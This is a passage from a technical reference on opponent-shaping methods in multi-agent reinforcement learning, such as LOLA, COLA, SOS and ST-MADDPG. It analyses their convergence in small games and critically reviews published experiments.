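$$f_1 = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1 + f_1, \theta_2).$$

With consistent update functions $f_1$ and $f_2$, each agent responds to the update the other really makes, including how that update depends on the first agent's parameters. If higher-order LOLA and its derivatives converge, the limit is consistent. Consistent LOLA (COLA) looks for such functions directly. It represents $f_1$ and $f_2$ as neural networks and trains them to reduce the difference between the two sides of each consistency equation, over parameters drawn from a chosen range. This takes only second derivatives of the agents' values, while higher-order LOLA needs higher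 derivatives as its order increases.

COLA found nearly consistent updates in the Tandem game, even where the recursion diverged. The remaining error was larger in the prisoner's dilemma. There, agents trained with COLA at $\alpha = 1$ still earned close to the best joint payoff, using a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat. At $\alpha = 0.03$, they defected, as did agents trained with the other methods. In a game where one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects it, only COLA consistently reached the fair split at a high $\alpha$.

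Consistency does not solve all of LOLA's problems. Letcher and colleagues had suggested that LOLA's false assumption about its opponent might explain why it moves away from stable solutions of the underlying game. *COLA* disproves this with a consistent pair of updates for the Tandem game that preserves none of the game's stable solutions. In the effort game, consistent agents also settle away from the equilibrium, at 0.32 instead of zero. Consistent updates may also not be unique, so two agents could each follow a consistent rule and still predict each other wrongly.

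COLA would be hard to use with large policies, because its networks take all the agents' parameters as inputs and return a change for every parameter. A version that works on actions might be more practical. Its update functions would take the state and the two actions and return a small change to each action, with the critics' slopes replacing $\nabla V_1$ and $\nabla V_2$. This version could correct the assumption that the other agent is naive, but it would still ignore interference between states and the matrix $JJ^{\top}$.

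### When the opponent's critic is hidden

So far, agent 1 has had access to agent 2's critic or to the rewards it needs to train one. An independent opponent might reveal neither. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, work with an estimate of the opponent's Q-function instead of its policy parameters. Their agent learns the value $Q(s, a, b)$ of its own action $a$ when the opponent plays $b$. In the next state, it averages over its beliefs about the opponent's action:

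$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{b \sim p(b \mid s')}\big[Q(s', a', b)\big].$$

The agent can form the beliefs $p$ by counting the opponent's past actions. It can instead model the opponent as a learner that reasons about the agent in turn, or combine several such models.

An estimated Q-function could replace agent 2's critic in OffPA2 if its slopes were accurate, but agent 1 would still have to observe agent 2's rewards or assume what they are. In a zero-sum game, agent 2's rewards are the negative of agent 1's, but in a social dilemma, a wrong assumption could reverse the predicted incentive. Gallego and colleagues use their estimates to predict the opponent's actions and respond to them, whereas Duque and colleagues explain that LOQA shapes the opponent by treating its policy as a softmax over its Q-values.

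Agent 1 could also estimate agent 2's response without a critic for agent 2, by varying its own behaviour and watching how agent 2 changes. In the effort game, if agent 2 starts at zero effort, it moves to 0.10 when agent 1's effort is 0.5 and to 0.12 when agent 1's effort is 0.6. An extra 0.1 of effort from agent 1 therefore adds 0.02 to agent 2's step, a rate of 0.2. Agent 1 gains 2 from each unit of agent 2's effort, so the shaping term is 0.4, the same value OffPA2 gets from the exact critic.

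This estimate does not require $\hat\eta$, and it includes the effects of Adam and of parameters shared between states. But agent 2 will not normally return to the same starting point for a second trial, and its behaviour also changes for other reasons, so agent 1 would need many observations to separate its own influence from those other causes.

DUOS moves this learning into a separate training phase. Lee and colleagues train a network as an update rule for repeated two-action games. After each match, the network receives a few statistics for every state, including how often the opponent chose each action and the agent's average reward, and adjusts the agent's action probabilities. They train it over lifetimes of 100 matches. At first, 40% of these are against a copy of itself, 40% against naive learners, and the rest against opponents that almost always play the same action. Once trained,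 the rule needs no access to the opponent's policy, parameters or rewards.

Lee and colleagues note that even M-FOS, in its standard version, observes both players' policies in matrix games and both players' rewards in the Coin Game.

In the tournament, DUOS had the best average score of the four methods that played all five games, but it came third of five methods in the Coin Game. That game has too many states for a separate adjustment in each, so the rule could only multiply an ordinary policy-gradient step by a number between −1 and 1. Training kept that number close to 1, so the agent behaved almost like an ordinary policy-gradient learner.

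## When anticipating updates converge

An agent can predict its opponent's next step perfectly and still never converge to a policy. Whether the agents converge, and to which policies, depends on the game, the learning rate and the prediction length.

### Damping a rotation

In the simplest game that defeats naive learners, each agent chooses any real number and the payoffs are

$$Q_1 = a_1 a_2, \qquad Q_2 = -a_1 a_2.$$

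Agent 1 gains when the two numbers have the same sign, and agent 2 gains when they have opposite signs. The only equilibrium is where both numbers are zero. This is a simpler version of the rotational game from the OffPA2 experiments, and naive learners spiral outwards in both games for the same reason. Their gradients here are $a_2$ and $-a_1$, and Letcher and colleagues show that every update with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1 + \alpha^2$.

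An LA agent 1 predicts the change $\Delta a_2 = -\hat\eta a_1$, and agent 2 predicts $\Delta a_1 = \hat\eta a_2$. Their gradients become

$$a_2 - \hat\eta a_1 \quad\text{and}\quad -a_1 - \hat\eta a_2.$$

The matrix of this linear system has eigenvalues $-\hat\eta \pm i$. The imaginary part is the rotation, and the negative real part is damping, which pulls the agents inwards. One update multiplies the squared distance by $(1 - \alpha\hat\eta)^2 + \alpha^2$. This is below one, and learning converges, when

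$$\alpha(1 + \hat\eta^2) < 2\hat\eta.$$

For LOLA, agent 1's shaping term equals its look-ahead term, $-\hat\eta a_1$, so the damping doubles and the eigenvalues are $-2\hat\eta \pm i$. The table shows the results at $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Rule | Prediction length | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | – | doubles every 139 updates |
| LA | 0.01 | doubles every 174 updates |
| LOLA | 0.01 | doubles every 232 updates |
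| LA | 0.5 | halves every 15 updates |
| LOLA | 0.5 | halves every 7 updates |

A prediction length of 0.01 gives some damping, but not enough to offset the outward push of each finite step. At this learning rate, LA needs $\hat\eta$ above about 0.05, half the learning rate, and LOLA needs it above about 0.025.

Zhang and Lesser proved more generally that in two-player games with two actions each, the strategies of two LA players converge to a Nash equilibrium if the prediction length is short enough. The strategies also converge if only one player forecasts and the other learns naively, although this halves the damping in the game above. Earlier work on two naive learners had shown only that their average payoffs converge.

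The proof assumes infinitely small learning steps, for which any positive $\hat\eta$ gives enough damping, so it does not account for the failure of $\hat\eta = 0.01$ at $\alpha = 0.1$. It does require $\hat\eta$ to be small enough that a forecast doesn't reverse the sign of a player's gradient at the edge of the strategy space. The mismatched teammates described earlier, who each wait for the other to move, violate this condition.

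Song, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *Convergence of Multi-Agent Learning with a Finite Step Size in General-Sum Games*, removed the assumption of infinitely small steps. Their method keeps forecasts within the valid range of probabilities. It also shortens the prediction length whenever the strategies have stopped moving but the forecasts still differ from them, which would let the mismatched teammates move again. Their guarantee requires both the learning rate and the initial prediction length to be below $1/(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$, where $\delta_i$ is the gap between player $i$'s highest and lowest payoffs. In the rotational game from the OffPA2 experiments, both gaps are 3, so the limit is one sixth. The published setting of 0.8 is almost five times as large. LA-OffPA2 still came close to the equilibrium, so the limit is conservative, but no guarantee covers that experiment.

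### Equilibria that move or disappear

LA changes how the agents approach an equilibrium but does not move it. At an equilibrium in the interior of the action space, agent 2 has no incentive to move, so $\Delta a_2 = 0$ and the look-ahead term vanishes. The shaping term does not contain $\Delta a_2$, so it can push the agents away from the equilibrium. In the rotational game, the shaping term also vanishes at the equilibrium, because agent 1's payoff does not depend on $a_2$ when its own action is zero.

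In the game with two levels of effort, the shaping term moves a LOLA agent 1 and a naive agent 2 to $a_1 = a_2 = 2\hat\eta$. The payoffs there are

$$4\hat\eta - 2\hat\eta^2 \ \text{ for agent 1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\hat\eta^2 \ \text{ for agent 2}.$$

Agent 1 does best at $\hat\eta = 1$, where each agent gets 2. Above $\hat\eta = 2$, agent 2 keeps gaining, but agent 1's payoff is negative, so it would have done better as a naive learner. Tuning $\hat\eta$ therefore also changes which solution the agents reach and how they share the gains, whereas a learning rate normally affects only how fast and how reliably an agent reaches a solution.

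The shift can also hurt everyone. The tandem game of Letcher and colleagues has two riders who sit on one bicycle facing opposite ways and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$. Each prefers to pedal forwards, but their efforts oppose each other. Their losses are $(x+y)^2 - 2x$ and $(x+y)^2 - 2y$. Every pair with $x + y = 1$ is an equilibrium, and the two losses then sum to zero. A LOLA rider expects the other to ease off if it pushes harder. Both therefore push harder, and neither eases off. If the prediction length $\eta$ is below one quarter, they settle where

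$$x + y = \frac{1 - 2\eta}{1 - 4\eta}.$$

At $\eta = 0.1$, the sum is $\tfrac{4}{3}$ and the average loss is $\tfrac{4}{9}$ instead of zero. At $\eta = \tfrac14$, the denominator is zero, so there is no resting point. At this and larger values of $\eta$, riders who start at an equilibrium push harder without limit.

### Stable opponent shaping

Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number $p$ between 0 and 1. At $p = 0$ the method is LA and at $p = 1$ it is LOLA. Let $g$ be the LA gradients of all the agents joined into one vector, $h$ their shaping terms, and $\xi$ their ordinary gradients. The agents follow $g + p\,h$, and SOS chooses $p$ at every update as the smaller of two numbers:

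- $p_1$ is 1 if $h$ and $g$ point in broadly the same direction, meaning $h \cdot g \ge 0$. Otherwise it is the smaller of 1 and $a\|g\|^2/|h \cdot g|$, for a constant $a$ between 0 and 1.
- $p_2$ is $\|\xi\|^2$ if $\|\xi\|$ is below a threshold $b$, and 1 otherwise.

The first number keeps the combined update within 90 degrees of the LA update, so learning cannot stop at a point where LA would continue. The second reduces shaping toward zero near an equilibrium, so SOS converges there as LA does.

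Letcher and colleagues proved that, with small enough learning rates, both LA and SOS converge to a stable fixed point if they start close enough to it. At such a point all ordinary gradients are zero and, to first order, nearby gradients do not push the agents further away. They also proved that both methods almost surely avoid strict saddles, which are unstable in at least one direction. In 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS reached an average loss of zero, while LOLA stayed at $\tfrac49$. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA.

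SOS loses any benefit that depends on leaving the equilibrium. In the effort game, the only fixed point is at zero effort, so two SOS agents that converge both earn nothing, while two LOLA agents with $\hat\eta = 0.2$ both gain. SOS agents can still learn tit-for-tat because it is already an equilibrium of the repeated game, so shaping only has to steer them towards it.

The guarantees are local. They assume smooth losses and a game Hessian (the matrix of derivatives of $\xi$) that is invertible at the fixed point. The tandem game's Hessian is not invertible at its equilibria because they form a line, so the evidence for SOS in that game is mainly experimental. The agents also need exact first and second derivatives of everyone's losses. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) still assumes access to the opponent's rewards, gradients and learning algorithm.

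Noise would weaken SOS's safeguards. Suppose OffPA2 used the SOS rule with minibatch gradients, and sampling noise alone typically made $\|\xi\|$ about 0.3. With $b = 0.1$, the value Letcher and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma, the measured gradient norm would usually exceed the threshold even at an exact equilibrium, so the second safeguard would leave the shaping term at full strength.

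### Prediction lengths in the OffPA2 experiments

OffPA2 has no counterpart to $p$. Its prediction length, $\hat\eta$, is constant within a run, and Bighashdel and colleagues varied it on the third level of the Exit-Room game, with four runs per value. LOLA-OffPA2 lost the benefit of anticipation at $\hat\eta = 0.1$, and learning became unstable at 1.3, only 30% above the value of 1 used in the main experiment. They suggest the instability may be due to the upper bound in their Theorem 2.

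Nor does a good value for one game suit another, as their settings show.

| Task | Method | $\hat\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | HLA-OffPA2 | 0.003 |
| Half-cheetah and walker | HLA-OffPA2 | 0.004 |
| Reacher | HLA-OffPA2 | 0.007 |
| Physical deception | HLA-OffPA2 | 0.01 |
| Predator-prey | HLA-OffPA2 | 0.04 |
| Particle coordination | HLA-OffPA2 | 0.1 |
| Rotational game | LA-OffPA2 | 0.8 |
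| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | LOLA-OffPA2 | 0.8 |
| Exit-Room | LOLA-OffPA2 | 1 |

The largest value is more than 300 times the smallest. Part of the reason may be the scale of the rewards, because $\hat\eta$ multiplies a critic's slope. If all payoffs in the game $Q_1 = a_1a_2$, $Q_2 = -a_1a_2$ are multiplied by $c$, the condition for LA to converge becomes

$$\alpha(1 + c^2\hat\eta^2) < 2\hat\eta.$$

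With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\hat\eta = 1$, the left side is 0.2 for the original payoffs and 2.6 when they are five times as large. The right side is 2 in both cases, so changing the payoffs' units can make a stable setting diverge.

Bighashdel and colleagues found that some values of $\hat\eta$ did worse than no anticipation. They attribute this difficulty to the nonlinear relation between $\hat\eta$ and the step it implies in parameter space, and expect it to matter more in complex games. They suggest adjusting $\hat\eta$ during training, but warn that a simple decay such as $1/t$ would ignore the dynamics of the game.

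The two small games illustrate the problem with simple decay. In the rotational game with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1, LA agents that set $\hat\eta = 1/t$ would start circling outwards again after about 20 updates, when $\hat\eta$ falls below 0.05. In the effort game, the same schedule would gradually return LOLA agents to zero effort and remove the gain from shaping.

### Critics and policies that change together

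The proofs for LA and SOS treat the gradient as a fixed function of the agents' current parameters. In OffPA2, the gradient also depends on critics that are still learning, on the errors in their derivatives, and on the contents of the replay buffer. Two updates from the same policies can therefore point in different directions.

Delay alone can cancel the damping. A simple model, made for this reference, takes the rotational gradients of LA but evaluates them at an average of past actions instead of the current ones. Let this average adapt $\beta$ times as fast as the policies, and let all the learning steps be very small. With current gradients, any positive $\hat\eta$ would converge. With delayed ones, the agents converge only if

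$$\hat\eta > \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

At $\hat\eta = 0.5$, the critics would have to adapt more than twice as fast as the policies. The published rotational game avoids this problem because its payoffs depend only on the current actions, which are inputs to the critic. In a longer game, later rewards depend on policies that keep changing, so the critics have to keep adapting.

Zhang and Lesser gave the related advice in 2010 that, in a practical version of their method based on Q-learning, policies should not take larger steps than the values. Convergence proofs for actor-critic methods often make the stronger assumption that the policy's learning rate becomes negligible compared with the critic's, so the critic behaves as if the policies were fixed. Bighashdel and colleagues report a single fixed learning rate of 0.01 for each of their games up to particle coordination.

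Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024) used such a separation to prove one of the more general results, in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*. Each agent keeps a table of values for its own actions and slowly shifts its policy towards the action with the highest value. The game has finitely many states and actions, and the agents learn from each transition as it happens, without replay. Their policies converge to a set defined by approximate equilibria, though not necessarily to a single point.

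The size of that set depends on how closely a single function, called a near-potential function, can match every agent's gain from changing its own policy. The fit is perfect in a game with identical rewards but poor in the rotational game, where any change in $a_2$ that makes increasing $a_1$ better for agent 1 also makes that increase worse for agent 2. The guarantee is thus weakest in the kind of game LA was invented for, and it covers only naive learners.

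Most of the theory that covers neural networks concerns single agents. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, proved that an actor-critic method with multi-layer networks converges to a global optimum. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^3$ for an error of $\epsilon$, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. *Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) covers several decentralised agents, but its bounds still include the critic's error. Even two-player zero-sum games are difficult once they have many states. *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) notes that its fast rate does not immediately apply to them, because a player's return is not a concave function of its policy.

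Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, proved that leader-follower learning converges locally when the leader learns much more slowly than the follower and both have unbiased gradient estimates. HLA-OffPA2 also has a leader and a follower, but its gradients are biased because they come from a learned critic held fixed, and its agents can swap roles at any update.

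### Extragradient and averaging versions of MADDPG

Another approach keeps MADDPG's objective and replay buffer and changes only how the agents update their parameters. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sidahmed and Chavdarova, 2024) does this with two methods from the study of variational inequalities, a general framework for finding equilibria.

The first is the extragradient method, which dates from 1976. All the policies and critics take a provisional step, and the algorithm then computes gradients at the provisional parameters and applies them to the original ones. In the rotational game this gives the same update as LA with $\hat\eta = \alpha$. It converges for any learning rate below 1, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ it takes 139 updates to halve the distance from equilibrium, while LA with $\hat\eta = 0.5$ takes 15. Setting the prediction length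 separately from the learning rate is harder but can give much stronger damping.

The second method is also called lookahead, but it involves no prediction. The agents train normally for $k$ rounds, and then every network moves part of the way back to its saved earlier weights. When learning circles an equilibrium, this moves the weights to a point inside the circle. In the rotational game, ten naive steps at $\alpha = 0.1$ leave the agents about 5% further from equilibrium than when they started. Moving them halfway back to their starting point leaves them 10% closer than when they started.

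Sidahmed and Chavdarova tested both methods for 60,000 episodes per run. In rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, ordinary training eventually moved away from the equilibrium, while averaging consistently ended near it. The extragradient version did only slightly better than ordinary training, which fits its weak damping in the rotational game. In predator-prey, they matched agents trained in different ways against each other. Predators trained with averaging earned 7.41 against ordinarily trained prey, and ordinarily trained predators earned 2.99. With five runs each and standard deviations of about 1.7, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

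The results in physical deception were less clear. At equilibrium, the adversary should win half the time. It won 45% of the time with ordinary training, 53% with averaging and 56% with extragradient, with standard deviations of 11 to 27 percentage points.

Both methods have guarantees if the game is monotone. Let $F$ be the agents' gradients joined into one vector with the signs reversed. The game is monotone if, for any two sets of parameters $z$ and $z'$,

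$$\big(F(z) - F(z')\big)\cdot(z - z') \ge 0.$$

The rotational game satisfies the monotonicity condition with equality, and the effort game also satisfies it. A game in which two agents can settle on either of two separate landmarks is not monotone, because the equilibria of a monotone game form a connected set. Games between neural networks will rarely be monotone in the networks' weights.

Newer work improves these methods within the monotone setting. Sanyal, Sidahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games*, proved that averaging with fixed settings converges in smooth monotone games if the learning rate is small enough. They also chose the settings based on how fast the game rotates, instead of by trial and error, and tested this on small games with known formulas. A similar rule could in principle set OffPA2's $\hat\eta$, but it would have to estimate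 the rotation from the critics' mixed derivatives, which are hard to learn. Extragradient's second gradient evaluation is easier to avoid. According to *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (2026), optimistic methods replace it with an extrapolation from earlier gradients.

None of these methods includes a shaping term, so they can stabilise learning but give an agent no reason to reciprocate in the prisoner's dilemma. Sidahmed and Chavdarova's experiments also cast doubt on the common practice of judging convergence by whether rewards level off. In rock-paper-scissors, ordinarily trained agents kept repeating a few actions and tying. Their rewards levelled off, although a better player could easily have beaten them. Agents trained with averaging played close to the equilibrium, but their rewards never levelled off.

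## Predicting a full response instead of one step

The methods described so far predict only one or a few of the opponent's learning steps. If the opponent learns slowly, these steps are only a small part of its eventual response. In the effort game, for example, a step of size 0.2 takes agent 2 only a fifth of the way to its best action. Agent 1 could instead try to predict where agent 2 will end up. It can calculate this from critics, assuming agent 2 will settle on its best response, or learn from past interactions how agent 2 changes.

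### Differentiating through a best response

The calculation treats the agents as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses its best response. Let agent 1 lead, and let $\theta_2^*(\theta_1)$ be agent 2's best response to $\theta_1$. At a best response, no small change of policy helps agent 2, so

$$\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\big(\theta_1, \theta_2^*(\theta_1)\big) = 0.$$

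This is true for every $\theta_1$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\theta_1$ is also zero:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2 + (\nabla_{\theta_1}\theta_2^*)\,\nabla^2_{\theta_2}V_2 = 0.$$

The implicit function theorem justifies this step if the follower's Hessian, $\nabla^2_{\theta_2}V_2$, is invertible. Solving for $\nabla_{\theta_1}\theta_2^*$ gives the leader's total derivative:

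$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 - (\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2)\,(\nabla^2_{\theta_2}V_2)^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1.$$

The second term is LOLA's shaping term with $-(\nabla^2_{\theta_2}V_2)^{-1}$ in place of the prediction length $\eta$. The leader therefore doesn't have to guess a prediction length, because the curvature of the follower's return determines how far the follower will move.

In the effort game, agent 2's best response is $a_2 = a_1$. The second derivative of its payoff in its own action is $-1$, the mixed derivative is 1, and each unit of its effort is worth 2 to agent 1. The total derivative of agent 1's payoff is therefore $-a_1 + 2$. Agent 1, the leader, settles at $a_1 = 2$, agent 2 matches it, and both receive a payoff of 2. With one-step anticipation at $\hat\eta = 0.2$, both agents settled at an effort of only 0.4.

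*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes LOLA as a first-order truncation of the total derivative. For a small enough $\eta$,

$$-(\nabla^2_{\theta_2}V_2)^{-1} = \eta\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\big(I + \eta\,\nabla^2_{\theta_2}V_2\big)^k,$$

and LOLA keeps only the first term, $\eta$. In the effort game the series is $0.2 + 0.16 + 0.128 + \dots$, which adds up to 1. The first five terms give 0.67, the share of the gap that agent 2 closes in five steps.

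The leader's advantage depends on commitment. At $a_1 = a_2 = 2$, agent 1 could earn 4 in a single round by dropping its effort to zero. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out, an agent leads only if the follower can observe its policy. Among learning agents, the follower "observes" the leader's policy only by training against it, so the leader must change its policy slowly enough for the follower to keep up.

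### Estimating the total derivative from stored transitions

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula*, added this leader to MADDPG. Their method, ST-MADDPG, is for two-player zero-sum games, where one critic $Q$ serves both agents. Agent 1 maximises and agent 2 minimises

$$J(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[Q(s, \mu_{\theta_1}(s), \mu_{\theta_2}(s))\big],$$

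averaged over states from the replay buffer. With $G_i = \nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_{\theta_i}(s)$ as before, the chain rule gives three of the four parts of the total derivative:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J = \mathbb{E}_s[G_i\nabla_{a_i}Q], \qquad \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}J = \mathbb{E}_s\big[G_1(\nabla_{a_1}\nabla_{a_2}Q)\,G_2^{\top}\big].$$

The remaining part is the inverse of the follower's Hessian. For a policy with 5,189 parameters, like the one described earlier, this matrix has about 27 million entries, so ST-MADDPG avoids building it. An update works as follows:

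1. Sample a minibatch and train the critic as in MADDPG.
2. Compute $\nabla_{\theta_2}J$.
3. Find the vector $x$ that solves $(\nabla^2_{\theta_2}J + \lambda I)\,x = \nabla_{\theta_2}J$.
4. Update the leader along $\nabla_{\theta_1}J - (\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}J)\,x$.
5. Update the follower with its ordinary gradient.

Step 3 uses conjugate gradients, an iterative method that requires only products of the Hessian with vectors. Each product takes about 1.5 times as much computation as a gradient, and five iterations are usually enough, so the leader's correction takes about as much computation as 7.5 gradients. Training takes only about twice as long as with MADDPG because most of the time is spent playing the games.

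The regulariser $\lambda$ keeps the inverse from becoming too large. The leader then acts as if the follower paid an extra penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta_2\|^2$, although the follower pays no such penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the leader uses the full total derivative, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a naive learner. In the effort game, the regularised leader expects the response $a_1/(1+\lambda)$ and settles at

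$$a_1 = \frac{2}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 4$ this is 0.4, the same as one-step anticipation with $\hat\eta = 0.2$. If $\lambda$ is much larger than the follower's curvature, the correction is close to LOLA's shaping term with $\eta = 1/\lambda$, so a heavily regularised leader no longer predicts a full response.

#### An error in the printed Hessian

The formula that Yang and colleagues print for the follower's Hessian appears to be incomplete. Differentiating $J$ twice with respect to $\theta_2$ gives

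$$\nabla^2_{\theta_2}J = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\underbrace{G_2(\nabla^2_{a_2}Q)\,G_2^{\top}}_{\text{missing}} + \underbrace{\textstyle\sum_k (\nabla^2_{\theta_2}\mu^k)\,\partial Q/\partial a_2^k}_{\text{printed}}\Big],$$

where $k$ runs over the components of agent 2's action. The missing term contains the curvature of the critic in the follower's action. In the effort game with $a_2 = \theta_2$, it is the whole Hessian. Without it, the leader would settle at $2/\lambda$, which is 0.5 instead of 0.4 at $\lambda = 4$, and 20 instead of 1.8 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

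This is probably a misprint. Yang and colleagues computed the Hessian products by automatic differentiation, which includes both terms if applied to $J$. Their printed algorithm also omits the discount factor from the critic's target and uses the current state instead of the next one, although the formula in their text is correct.

The choice of critic matters more. If the critic uses ReLU units, the missing term and the mixed derivative are both zero almost everywhere, so the leader would learn exactly like a MADDPG agent. Yang and colleagues do not report which activation function they used.

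#### Approximations that remain

ST-MADDPG predicts a change in the follower's parameters, so it accounts for interference between states and for actions whose components change together. However, the leader needs the follower's parameters, a requirement that Yang and colleagues list as a limitation.

The critic is still fixed while the leader calculates the response. At the random start of the prisoner's dilemma, the exact critic's mixed derivative is zero in every state, so the leader's correction is zero for any positive $\lambda$. Predicting a full response does not give the leader credit for later replies if the critic omits them.

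### Tests in competitive robotics

Yang and colleagues tested ST-MADDPG only in zero-sum games, where the correction works differently from shaping in a social dilemma. In these games, the correction contains the factor $\nabla_{\theta_2}J$, which is zero once the follower reaches a best response. The correction therefore acts only while the follower is still adapting, and it cannot hold the agents at a point where one of them would prefer to move. It can still change which fixed points are stable. Fiez and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games the only stable points of the leader-follower dynamics are Stackelberg equilibria, whereas ordinary simultaneous learning can settle at points that are not Nash equilibria.

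In the cartpole game, a spring connects two carts, each balancing a pole. When one pole falls, its agent loses a point per step and the other agent gains one, until the second pole falls. Yang and colleagues trained four pairs of agents per method and had every player 1 meet every player 2 in 20 games, for 320 games per method. With MADDPG, player 1's mean score was 49.8, and individual scores ranged from −877 to 920. With player 1 as leader and $\lambda = 1$, the mean was 135 and the follower never won by more than 87. Some leaders learned to pull the follower out of the frame.

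The game is symmetric, so MADDPG's mean of 49.8 must come from chance differences between the trained agents. The leader's extra 85 points are not much larger than that, so the lack of heavy defeats is better evidence of an advantage. In another version of the game, player 1 had only 30% of player 2's strength. Player 1 did much worse than player 2 under MADDPG, but as leader it was about even, with a mean score of 4.57.

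In the Hopper experiment, a one-legged robot learns to hop while an adversary pushes its foot. The robot is the leader, and $\lambda = 5000$. Yang and colleagues trained 20 pairs per method. They also tested ST-PPO, an approximate alternative to the total derivative in which the follower takes ten times as many learning steps as the leader. ST-PPO is built on PPO, a standard on-policy method. The table shows average rewards.

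| Test | ST-MADDPG | MADDPG | ST-PPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary from training | 5,114 | 1,602 | 522 | 474 |
| No disturbance | 5,415 | 2,437 | 510 | 496 |
| Random forces up to 0.1 N | 5,463 | 2,424 | 531 | 486 |
| Random forces up to 10 N | 4,928 | 1,991 | 540 | 474 |

ST-MADDPG differs from MADDPG by a statistically significant amount in all four tests, but ST-PPO does not differ significantly from PPO in any of them. Against the adversary, ST-MADDPG scored 3.19 times as much as MADDPG, which is an increase of 219%, not the 319% that Yang and colleagues report. Each robot in that test faced the adversary it had trained with, so the two methods met different opponents. The other tests are fairer. ST-MADDPG scored more than twice as much as MADDPG even with no disturbance, which suggests that much of the gain is in hopping itself.

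The comparison with the approximate alternative is weaker. The two methods need similar amounts of computation, roughly 8.5 gradients per update for the total derivative and 11 for the extra follower steps. But PPO without any leader already scored far below MADDPG on this task, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the leader update from that of the base algorithm. A MADDPG follower with ten steps per update would have been a better control.

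Outside zero-sum games, extra follower steps cannot replace the total derivative. In the effort game, a leader without the implicit term follows the gradient $-a_1$ and ends at zero effort, however quickly agent 2 responds. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar shortcut for a single agent, dropping that term and letting the follower learn faster.

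In the fencing game, an attacker with a seven-jointed robot arm earns a point by holding its sword in a target area, but loses ten if the protector's sword touches it there. Yang and colleagues compared MADDPG with six versions of ST-MADDPG, in which either agent led and $\lambda$ was 50, 500 or 1,000. They trained ten attackers in each setting and tested each attacker in 100 games against a hand-designed protector.

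The two best attackers were both leaders, at $\lambda = 500$ and $\lambda = 50$. Since 30 of the 70 attackers were leaders, this would happen by chance 18% of the time. Both learned to lure the protector into a position where its arm could hardly manoeuvre. Many attackers in every setting learned to attack rarely, and some aggressive leaders did badly.

### Noise in the inverse

When a follower's return has almost no curvature in some direction, a small error in estimating that curvature greatly changes the predicted response. The simple rotational game is an extreme case. Agent 2's payoff is linear in its own action, so the payoff's Hessian with respect to that action is zero, and the leader's correction is undefined without regularisation.

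Regularisation can also make the inverse larger. A minimising follower should have positive curvature, but a neural network's return can have negative curvature in some directions. If the curvature in one direction is $-0.9$, setting $\lambda = 1$ raises it to 0.1, whose inverse is 10. Conjugate gradients may also fail if any curvature remains negative after regularisation. This helps explain the large values of $\lambda$ in the harder tasks. At $\lambda = 5000$, the hopper's leader may in effect have been anticipating a single step of size 0.0002.

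Sampling biases the predicted response. Suppose the follower's true curvature is 1 and minibatches give estimates of 0.5 and 1.5 equally often. The inverses are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33, so the leader overestimates the response by a third. With $\lambda = 4$, the overestimate is only 1%.

The correction is also a product of averages over states, and the errors in these factors are correlated if they are all estimated from the same minibatch. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021), which uses the same regularised inverse, calls multiplying separate estimates a heuristic and leaves open how the batch size affects the result. With a replay buffer, an agent could easily draw a separate minibatch for each factor. This would remove the correlation between the errors but not the bias from inverting a noisy matrix.

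Researchers in bilevel optimisation, where one optimisation problem contains another, have studied more closely how to estimate the inverse Hessian. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization via Double-Momentum* (2021) multiplies independently sampled Hessian factors, with a bias that shrinks as more samples are used. Bohne, Kazantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Your Hypergradient is Skewed*, showed that such products can also have skewed errors, especially when the Hessian is ill-conditioned. They cancel part of the error by pairing each sampled Hessian with its mirror image around a reference. On four tasks, this lowered the loss by 4–25% relative to the best alternative. Their theory assumes that the follower's problem has a single, well-curved optimum, which a policy network's problem usually lacks. With several followers, the leader must invert a Hessian for their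 joint equilibrium. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) avoids this by using only first derivatives.

#### Letting the critic respond

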